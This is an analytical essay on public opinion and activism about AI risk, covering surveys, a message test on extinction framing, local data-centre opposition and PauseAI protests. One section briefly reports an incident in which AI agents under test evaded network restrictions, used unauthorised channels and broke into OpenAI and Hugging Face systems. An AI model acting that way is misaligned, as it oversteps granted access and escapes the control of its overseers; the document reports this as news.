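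AI ranks higher on other measures. In a June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). An issue can more easily be one of someone's top concerns for the next five years than one of the two that matter most now. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first at the American midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

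Salience was low in Europe too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI's specific effects, however, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues give a similar figure, around 60%, for concern about losing control of AI, based on Seismic's survey and other polls. So people seem about as ready to express concern about the remote-sounding danger as about the everyday ones.

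### Whether AI risk seems distant

In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 49% of American adults expected AI at the level of human experts within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Two-thirds thought advanced AI would probably do significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards. So roughly half of the public expects the technology that could cause a catastrophe to arrive soon. The poll did not measure when they expected it to do harm, so they may think the catastrophe itself is much further off or will never happen.

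People seem to see extinction from AI as a more remote possibility. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% included AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. As with climate change, it is hard to tell whether those who left out AI see the danger as far away or do not believe in it.

Many people expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own, even though job loss is supposed to be the AI risk that feels closest. In a survey of 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026 by King's College London (2026), nearly six in ten agreed that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology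 could make their own job obsolete, up 7 percentage points from a year earlier. That is less than half of the 57% in Seismic's five countries who were concerned about AI and jobs in general. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, so the exact gap means little, but the pattern resembles the one for climate change, where people rate their own risk below other people's.

The first claim, that people see global risks as distant, is therefore only partly true of AI. Catastrophe seems unlikely to many people, but the technology does not seem far off in time. People also do not see AI as only other people's problem. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), people more often expected negative than positive effects from AI over the next 20 years, both on society and on themselves.

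### Eighteen messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages to test which ones people find most persuasive. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk (the danger of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

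They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages, chosen at random. The person picked the best and the worst of the four. This means that each person saw a given message between three and four times on average:

15 questions × 4 messages / 18 = 3.3

Across the whole sample, that comes to about 3,500 showings per message and 10,600 per theme. In its simplest form, a message's score is the difference between how often people picked it as best and as worst, divided by how often they saw it:

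score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,500 times and picked it as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

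With so many choices, chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between themes. The small number of messages is a bigger problem. One of the three messages on mental health was a made-up confession by someone who had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. Since one awkward sentence can change a theme's score that much, three sentences on extinction cannot represent every way of talking about it.

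### Three reasons why extinction might not persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues use three findings from psychology to explain why extinction messages are weak. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies when people hear about AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people reduce by dismissing the message or clinging more firmly to what they already believe. A slogan saying that everyone will die may therefore attract people's attention and then lead them to reject it. But people evidently respond to some messages about death. In the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring mass death to mind, did better than those about inequality and mental health. The paper's own example of a subject that gripped the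 public is teenagers who died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero but rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported one such death.

Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every four months, it would be 8 times as great after one year and 32,768 times as great after five. Someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat every year would predict only a 36-fold increase over the five years, and would find a scenario of rapid AI takeover absurd. However, this bias should make people expect superhuman AI to arrive late, and half of Americans expect it within five years.

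The third reason, which is closest to the distance explanation, is that people remember information better and engage with it more easily when they can relate it to themselves. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but no one has lived through an AI takeover, and films about killer robots may make it seem like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy, but they argue that nuclear war was less remote from people's experience because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions had lived through the Second World War.

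The message test gives this third reason mixed support. Jobs and children are easy to relate to, but so are inequality and mental health, which did poorly. People without children also chose the children theme second. The jobs and children messages did best among older people, particularly those over 65 with adult children, although most Americans of that age have retired. They may be worrying about their children's and grandchildren's jobs. If so, a danger matters to them when it affects someone they care about, even if it doesn't affect them directly.

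| Theme | Already affecting people? | Reminder of death? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Yes | No | Highest |
| Children | Yes | Sometimes | High and the most consistent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Mostly not | Yes | Modest |
| Inequality | Yes | No | Low |
| Mental health | Yes | Sometimes | Low because of one message |
| Existential risk | No | Yes | Lowest |

The middle columns are rough judgements. If distance decided the order, the four present-day themes would come first and the two catastrophic ones last.

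### What the test can show about mobilisation

The themes also differ in how plausible, familiar and severe the harm is. Most people have known someone who lost a job, and few dispute that it happens. Extinction is far more severe and contested. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about AI. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs can agree that some workers will suffer, but it is harder to find common ground on whether AI will kill everyone.

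The guests are mostly experts and public figures, so their arguments are only a rough guide to what the public finds believable. Still, someone in the message test who doubts that AI could cause extinction has a good reason to pick a jobs message, regardless of how far off either harm is.

A forced choice also produces ranks and not levels. Every question has one best and one worst message, so some messages must score below zero even if people find all 18 very persuasive. In an invented example, two audiences would rank three messages identically although they react very differently:

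| Share who would sign a petition after reading about | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 42% | 9% |
| Children | 41% | 8% |
| Extinction | 40% | 1% |

A campaigner who talked about extinction would lose almost nothing with audience A but nearly everything with audience B, even though the MaxDiff scores might look the same for both. A test that asked each person about only one message, and compared each message with no message at all, would distinguish between the two audiences.

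Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted an official. The paper describes the task both as choosing the most compelling message and as choosing the one most likely to make people act, but these can be different messages. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought that retraining or protecting their position was up to them. The theme that came first in the test may therefore lead many people to retrain instead of going to a hearing, much as some farmers protect themselves from drought without trying to limit climate change.

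Seismic's search for people who are ready to act also gave mixed results. Statisticians sorted the respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about their attitudes, and the paper recommends two of these groups to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" protest more than most people and are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost all of their work. "World Guardians" vote and sign petitions, but they feel relatively secure in their own jobs and are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Only the first group fits the advice to talk about personal harms. Seismic picked both groups partly because they were already politically active, so neither is evidence that a particular worry makes people act.

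Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, which had already recommended everyday themes in its July 2025 report, so they were testing their own strategy. They also chose the messages for both sides of the comparison. This does not make the results wrong, and campaigners who want to prevent extinction have no obvious motive to play down the risk.

### An experiment on distance alone

An experiment on the distance explanation would keep the AI harm the same and change only how near it is. For example, three groups might read about an AI system escaping its developers' control and shutting down hospitals for a month. One group would read that experts expect this in their own state within two years, another in their own state in forty years, and the third on another continent within two years. All three versions would give the same probability, because readers might otherwise assume that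 a later event is less likely. A control group would read about something unrelated.

The researchers would then measure how close the danger felt to people and how much they believed in it, and invite each participant to write a letter to their representative, which the researchers would deliver. Detecting an effect as small as the average in the climate experiments would require thousands of participants.

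The effect of distance is harder to test for extinction, because extinction would kill people everywhere. Researchers could vary when a message says it might happen and how likely it is, but they could not describe it as happening only on another continent or only to people unlike the reader. The advice to bring AI risk closer geographically or socially may therefore be good, but following it means describing a different, smaller harm rather than making extinction feel nearer.

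Trippenbach and colleagues call for controlled studies that compare different ways of framing AI risk. Their own message test was not an experiment of this kind. In the As-If Machine experiments, people wrote themselves into a story about a satellite attack. The results suggest that a vivid personal story can change attitudes when people have not yet made up their minds. Many people are probably still undecided about AI, though they may make up their minds sooner if liberals and conservatives continue to move apart.

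### The case for talking about extinction

Some campaigners think that people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has argued that listeners take a claim less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

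A more practical argument is that people ask for remedies that fit the problem they have heard about. In the King's College London survey, more than half of every group supported government-guaranteed retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Neither policy would stop anyone from building a system that humans cannot control. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and such a drastic demand is hard to explain without explaining the danger.

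Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public anger about everyday harms can lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A scandal about chatbots and suicide, for instance, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They also admit that a campaign could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. How likely that is depends on what the campaign demands. An audit law written after a suicide may require companies to check how a chatbot talks to teenagers but not whether it can copy itself to another computer.

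People seem to accept blunt statements about extinction. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about a statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed. But agreeing takes no effort, and the survey did not ask people to choose between priorities.

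#### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares also tested the effect of hearing the argument at length. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

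The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody interfered with the companies. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers reported the midpoint of the median range, so a move from 40–60% to the next range up appeared as a 20-point rise. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

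People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the 15 near-newcomers lowered their estimate after an hour of talk about extinction, which counts somewhat against the idea that people reject such talk because it reminds them of death. But they had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and people who cannot bear the subject would have stayed at home. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority. The audience also put the risk at ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers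 had given in a 2023 survey, although the researchers' question did not include the assumption about companies.

The study had no comparison group, and half the audience did not complete both surveys. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and some people may have given higher answers because they knew what he hoped for. The results are reasonable evidence that a long, direct discussion can persuade interested listeners, but very weak evidence about the effect of a slogan on a poster.

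The talk made extinction seem more likely to the audience, and in that sense less distant, but that may not lead them to act. Kestin and Soares did not ask about action, and in Jain's poll voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to give AI priority. A follow-up that counted how many of the audience wrote to Congress or joined a group in the next three months would be more informative than another survey at the door.

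### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

People who worry about harms that AI already causes, such as biased software and surveillance, raise a different objection to talk of extinction. They fear that it draws attention away from these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

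Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

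Similarly, worry about COVID-19 did not reduce worry about climate change during the pandemic. The experimental result also means that campaigners who mention extinction need not expect people to become less concerned about jobs or children. The experiments were large enough that they probably would have detected a big effect. If each had about 3,600 participants in three equal groups, comparing two groups would reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.11. However, participants read only a few headlines once, and years of news about extinction could have a different effect.

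The experiments also don't show whether the distance of the danger makes warnings about extinction more or less persuasive. The catastrophic and immediate headlines described different harms, and so did the themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

Talk of extinction from AI may distract institutions from existing harms even if it does not distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis. The review leaves open whether talk of extinction affects research funding, expert attention and regulators' priorities. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from well-documented social and environmental harms. Unlike a person's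 capacity for concern, a regulator's budget is fixed for the year, so testing whether AI systems can escape human control may leave less money for investigating biased hiring software.

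## Data-centre opposition and campaigns on catastrophic AI risk

In February 2026 more than 300 people went to city hall in New Brunswick, New Jersey, to stop a data centre, a building full of computers like those that train and run AI systems. That month, more than 300 people also marched between AI companies' offices in London to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI. New Brunswick has about 55,000 residents and London about nine million. AI now has both a local and a global campaign, so it might seem to offer a direct test of whether people mobilise more against nearby dangers.

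### How large the local campaign is

Most figures on the local campaign come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an analyst at the firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, spread over 49 states. Opponents also collected more than 235,000 petition signatures in the quarter.

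Other counts use different definitions. An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers two years and separates projects that opponents blocked from those they delayed. Fortune (2026) gives the tracker's total for 2025. The data service Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

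| Period | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the first report | Blocked or delayed | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition (Heatmap Pro) | 25 projects |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |

Opposition is growing, but the $130 billion figure overstates what opponents have prevented, because it is the announced value of the projects and some of them will go ahead later or somewhere else. In Arizona, for example, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal after local authorities blocked the rezoning, then returned with a revised project that officials supported. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, about 4% of what analysts expect American data centres to need in 2035.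 Some of the apparent growth in the number of groups may come from better searching.

Polls show broad opposition too. In March 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that just 49% opposed new data centres nearby. The two results are closer than they look, because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed data centres. Among those who took a side, the share opposed was almost the same as Gallup's:

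49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

Local ballot results were even more one-sided. By November 4, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres, choosing tighter control in 46 of them. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. The exception was a small town in North Dakota, according to *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026).

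A measure often reaches the ballot only because opponents have already collected enough signatures, so the 47 places are not typical. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* also lists failed attempts. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Petitions are better evidence of mobilisation than votes, because voting takes little effort. In Frederick County, Maryland, campaigners needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge a rezoning and collected 21,029.

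Opponents also lose. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began a few weeks later.

### Nine days in New Brunswick

The New Brunswick site is a former car plant on Jersey Avenue, part of 22 acres that the city had wanted to redevelop for years. Amzak Capital Management, a Florida investment firm, took it over in September 2025 after the previous owners failed to repay $27.8 million, according to Jersey Digs' *New Brunswick Residents Win Fight Against Data Center*. The city's 2020 plan required a public park, but a new version allowed a 27,000-square-foot data centre instead. The council approved the new version at a first reading on February 4, 2026, before the public could see the text.

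Residents heard about the data centre nine days before the final vote on February 18. A video went viral, and campaigners put up flyers around the city and at Rutgers University, close to the site (Urbain, 2026, *New Jersey city spurns data center as defiance spreads*). They could work through existing organisations, including the Climate Revolution Action Network and a group called New Jersey Build Up Resistance Now. Charlie Kratovil, a candidate for mayor, belonged to the campaigning arm of the national environmental group Food & Water Watch.

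The council chamber seated barely 80, so most of the crowd stood outside in the rain and chanted. Before anyone could comment, the council announced it would remove the data centre from the plan and bring back the park, then voted 5–0 for the change. Some residents who had come to object thanked the council and complained instead that only 10% of the new flats would be affordable.

*New Brunswick City Council cancels proposed data center*, a report by the Rutgers student radio station WRSU, lists the organisers' objections: pollution, energy bills, water shortages, blackouts and possible health problems. The site was next to a middle school, and New Jersey households' energy costs had just risen by nearly 17% in a year. Press reports from the meeting do not mention anyone raising catastrophic AI risk. The closest comment was from a candidate for Congress, who told WRSU that people need to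 examine the harms of AI. Brandon Guillebeaux, a longtime resident, told Urbain that the data centre would have been worth it if it had brought thousands of jobs.

Dropping the data centre was also an easy concession for the council. The city said the project was not final and still needed the electricity company's approval (Knapp, 2026, *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*). The council had an older plan to go back to, and it could settle the matter with one vote.

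A campaign in Ypsilanti, Michigan, has had much more time but has no such vote to win. In December 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced a $1.2 billion computing centre beside a riverside park there. Hundreds of people have joined the campaign against it. Between 80 and 150 of them spoke at each township meeting over one summer, according to *How to Stop a Data Center* (2026), an account by the campaign's own members. The township board now opposes the project too, but the state constitution lets the university ignore local planning rules, so the campaign has only delayed the centre. The danger is as close as it was in New Brunswick and the campaign is probably better organised, but local politicians in Ypsilanti cannot block the project.

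### Protests about catastrophic risk

PauseAI, the best-known group protesting about catastrophic AI risk, wants to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In its largest recent march, on November 21, 2026, protesters walked from the BBC's offices in London to Downing Street with placards such as "AI is an extinction threat". *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) puts the turnout in the hundreds, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts it at about 1,000.

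Other protests have been smaller or newer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in late 2025. PauseAI's rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). By comparison, researchers counted 142 protests against data centres in 42 American states in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium* (2026).

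The gap is much narrower for signatures than for street protests. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, drew more than 30,000 signatures. Its October 2025 statement against superintelligence drew more than 100,000, which is still fewer than data-centre opponents collected in a single quarter. Many people seem willing to sign something about a global danger when signing takes a minute and someone has put the text in front of them.

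On a podcast, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explained the small crowds by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Many of them work in research or policy and have tried to persuade companies and governments from the inside. If she is right, the campaign is small partly because of the people it recruits from, regardless of how distant the danger seems to everyone else.

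People who join these protests often see the danger as close. Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign with PauseAI in Germany, once thought that machines would not surpass humans for at least 50 years. He became an activist after rapid improvements in AI changed his mind. Laiba Rehman, a student volunteer in Britain, told Huck magazine that AI could cause human extinction within two years (*The people fighting back against an AI future*). Both cases fit the distance explanation, but journalists look for striking stories, so they may not be typical. Expecting superhuman AI soon may be necessary for joining such a protest, but it is clearly not enough, since about half of Americans already expect it within five years without joining anything.

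### After the Hugging Face break-in and the midterms

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later described the incident as a warning. It made a risk that had seemed hypothetical more concrete. If closeness drives mobilisation, an event like this should lead more people to join campaigns.

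Turnout in London grew from just over 300 in February to between several hundred and 1,000 in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* links the November march to a series of incidents that included the break-in. But protests also followed warnings from AI insiders. In September the heads of large AI companies publicly warned about superintelligence, and PauseAI held its Berlin rally a few days later. Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said AI might soon wipe out humanity. These two protests followed the warnings more closely than they followed the break-in. People may have been waiting for someone they considered an authority to confirm the danger.

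A climate campaigner writing as climatexai argues in *Notes from the other existential risk* that no crisis is enough by itself. The argument draws on the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. After the break-in, people were shocked for a while. Then others pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, and news coverage moved on. Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan also led to far less change than the underlying problem called for. This is consistent with how quickly the effects of extreme weather on opinion fade, though a few well-known disasters cannot show what a larger AI accident would do.

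The midterm elections on November 3 helped the local campaign more directly, because the results of ballot measures became rules. Other cities followed within days. Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers" on November 10, although no company had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing pause until June 2027. The ballot measures dealt with sites, permits and taxes, so voters could not use them to express a view on whether companies should build superhuman AI.

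Brookings, a research institute in Washington, suggests that industry donors are spending on politics partly because local opposition to data centres could shape national AI policy. One of their campaign funds, Leading the Future, started with $140 million.

### What the difference in turnout shows

The two campaigns differ in what people object to as well as in how close it is. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April 2026, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the few remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. An incinerator or a large warehouse could provoke many of the same complaints. Most of the New Brunswick crowd had not come about AI risk, so the turnout there does not show that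 people respond more strongly to that risk when it is close.

According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that data centres meet the same resistance as solar farms, apartment buildings and any other large construction project in America. His argument fits the finding that wind farms and dams provoke as much conflict as fossil fuel projects, but it doesn't easily explain why data centres are so much less popular than nuclear power plants, or why opposition to them rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

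Nearness seems to affect what people think of data centres. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of online debates about data centres, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 30% of Americans said they make life worse for people living nearby and 39% said they harm the environment. Far more, 71%, would oppose one in their own area. Some people evidently have no strong view of data centres in general but don't want to live near one.

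But this may have nothing to do with psychological distance. A data centre's neighbours live with the noise and may pay for the new power lines, while people all over the world use the AI. Someone who weighs those drawbacks against the few permanent jobs on offer has good reason to object, however vividly or abstractly they picture the building. Guillebeaux's remark about jobs is a comparison of this kind. *The Infrastructure Divide* likewise describes public opinion as conditional acceptance, which depends on the drawbacks and benefits in each place.

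People also seem more likely to turn out when there is a decision to block. In Philadelphia, where officials had identified two possible sites but no company had filed a proposal, about 100 people rallied for a three-year ban. In New Brunswick, which has about a thirtieth of Philadelphia's population, three times as many people came when the council was about to vote. The two crowds had similar complaints. However, most Philadelphians live some distance from either site, so nearness may explain part of the difference.

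Like lists of famous protests, the tallies leave out places where no organised opposition formed. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups were opposing some 1,500 planned data centres. The 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter equal about 5% of those 1,500. Testing the distance explanation would require knowing what share of all proposed data centres meet organised opposition, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

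### Whether opponents of data centres take up wider AI concerns

People who oppose a local data centre could go on to join campaigns on catastrophic AI risk if they begin to worry about AI more broadly. The best evidence so far suggests this is not happening on a large scale. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adults from June and July.

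| Share of American adults | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Say the government does too little to regulate AI | 68% | 68% |

Opposition to data centres rose sharply while views of AI stayed the same. People's use of AI is also more closely linked to their views of it than to their opposition to data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But 64% of non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed a local data centre, so the opponents include many people who like AI and use it daily.

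The survey could have missed a modest effect. If a quarter of the people who turned against data centres had also become pessimistic about AI, the share of pessimists would have risen by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The second survey ended on July 19, probably too early to pick up any reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It also covers the whole public, but any change would probably be strongest among the few people who organise campaigns or go to hearings.

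There are signs of a connection between opponents of data centres and campaigners on catastrophic AI risk. On December 5, 2026, hundreds of people joined a "March Against the Machines" in London, organised by Pull the Plug. Opponents of planned data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff and marched with people whose banners read "Stop AI before it stops us", according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Spotlight PA found that some people in America join local fights over data centres because of existential fears about AI, and others because of light pollution. The Ypsilanti campaign opposes nuclear weapons and military AI as well as the loss of a park, and the township board cited nuclear weapons as its reason for objecting.

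Ypsilanti is a special case because the planned centre would serve a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the local project was itself linked to a global danger. The London march does not show which concern came first either. Someone who already feared AI may have joined a local campaign because it was the only one nearby.

National organisations are connecting the local fights, though mostly over resources. In June 2026, Food & Water Watch announced in *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) that more than 500 organisations had joined its call for a national halt. Drawing on eight publications and nine interviews, *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) found that environmental groups use the theme of "justice" to link digital rights, energy and the climate. This cause is broader than one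 town's water supply but differs from preventing human extinction.

A bill in Congress comes closest to joining the two campaigns' demands. It would stop companies from building large AI data centres until lawmakers pass comprehensive AI legislation that covers safety. Residents worried about electricity costs and campaigners worried about extinction could both support it. The bill has made little progress, partly because members of both parties fear losing ground to China.

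### Linking local fights to the global risk

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, thinks campaigners should make this connection deliberately. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, the group argues that movements need a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It says resistance to AI already exists, but in fragments such as the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and protests by Google employees against military work. The group argues that a movement would have to show people that these belong together and "tie the local to the global". Cathy Rogers, who works with the group, told Transformer that climate campaigners manage this because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming, even though they disagree about much else.

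A later Waging Nonviolence article (2026) presents data centres as the local, immediate and winnable fight that climate campaigners had been looking for. Its main example is Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people where Meta planned a data centre that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it in December 2021, but campaigners had allies in the national parliament, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Opponents of the project won a majority on the council, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The local fight also changed national rules, with the Netherlands restricting such centres to two sites.

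The article also reports a randomised trial in which Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. AI's effects on the environment were most strongly linked to willingness to act, while job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last. Anger, rather than fear, was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act.

The trial is useful because it measured willingness to act, but it is weak evidence about distance because environmental damage from AI includes carbon emissions, which are a global problem. The article calls the environmental effects the strongest "predictor" of willingness to act, which could mean that this argument persuaded the most people or that people who already cared about the environment were the readiest to act. If equal numbers read each argument, each group had about 315 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about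 d = 0.22 or more between two arguments. The argument about jobs also did much worse here than in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so the ranking seems to depend on the wording or on what researchers ask.

A more serious problem for this strategy is that companies can satisfy the neighbours without making AI any safer. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court and learned that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day during a severe shortage. Google went ahead with a smaller project that didn't use water cooling. In July 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52–0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If it becomes law, people who objected mainly to their bills may have no reason to keep protesting, even though the companies would still be building the same AI systems.

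Some AI safety advocates also worry about who would join a broad alliance. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm such an alliance, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Rogers replies that experts often underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

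### The case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates should not try to build a mass movement, because it would drift away from its purpose. He says a movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, but nobody knows which AI policies will stay useful that long. A campaign that had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable, and so would one that had united behind rules that apply only above a fixed amount of computing power used in training.

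Campaigners on AI risk also can't see whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which allowed them to move from seat belts to speed limits, but no similar count exists for the risk of extinction. Leicht expects that without clear demands or visible progress, more popular causes such as hostility to technology companies would take over.

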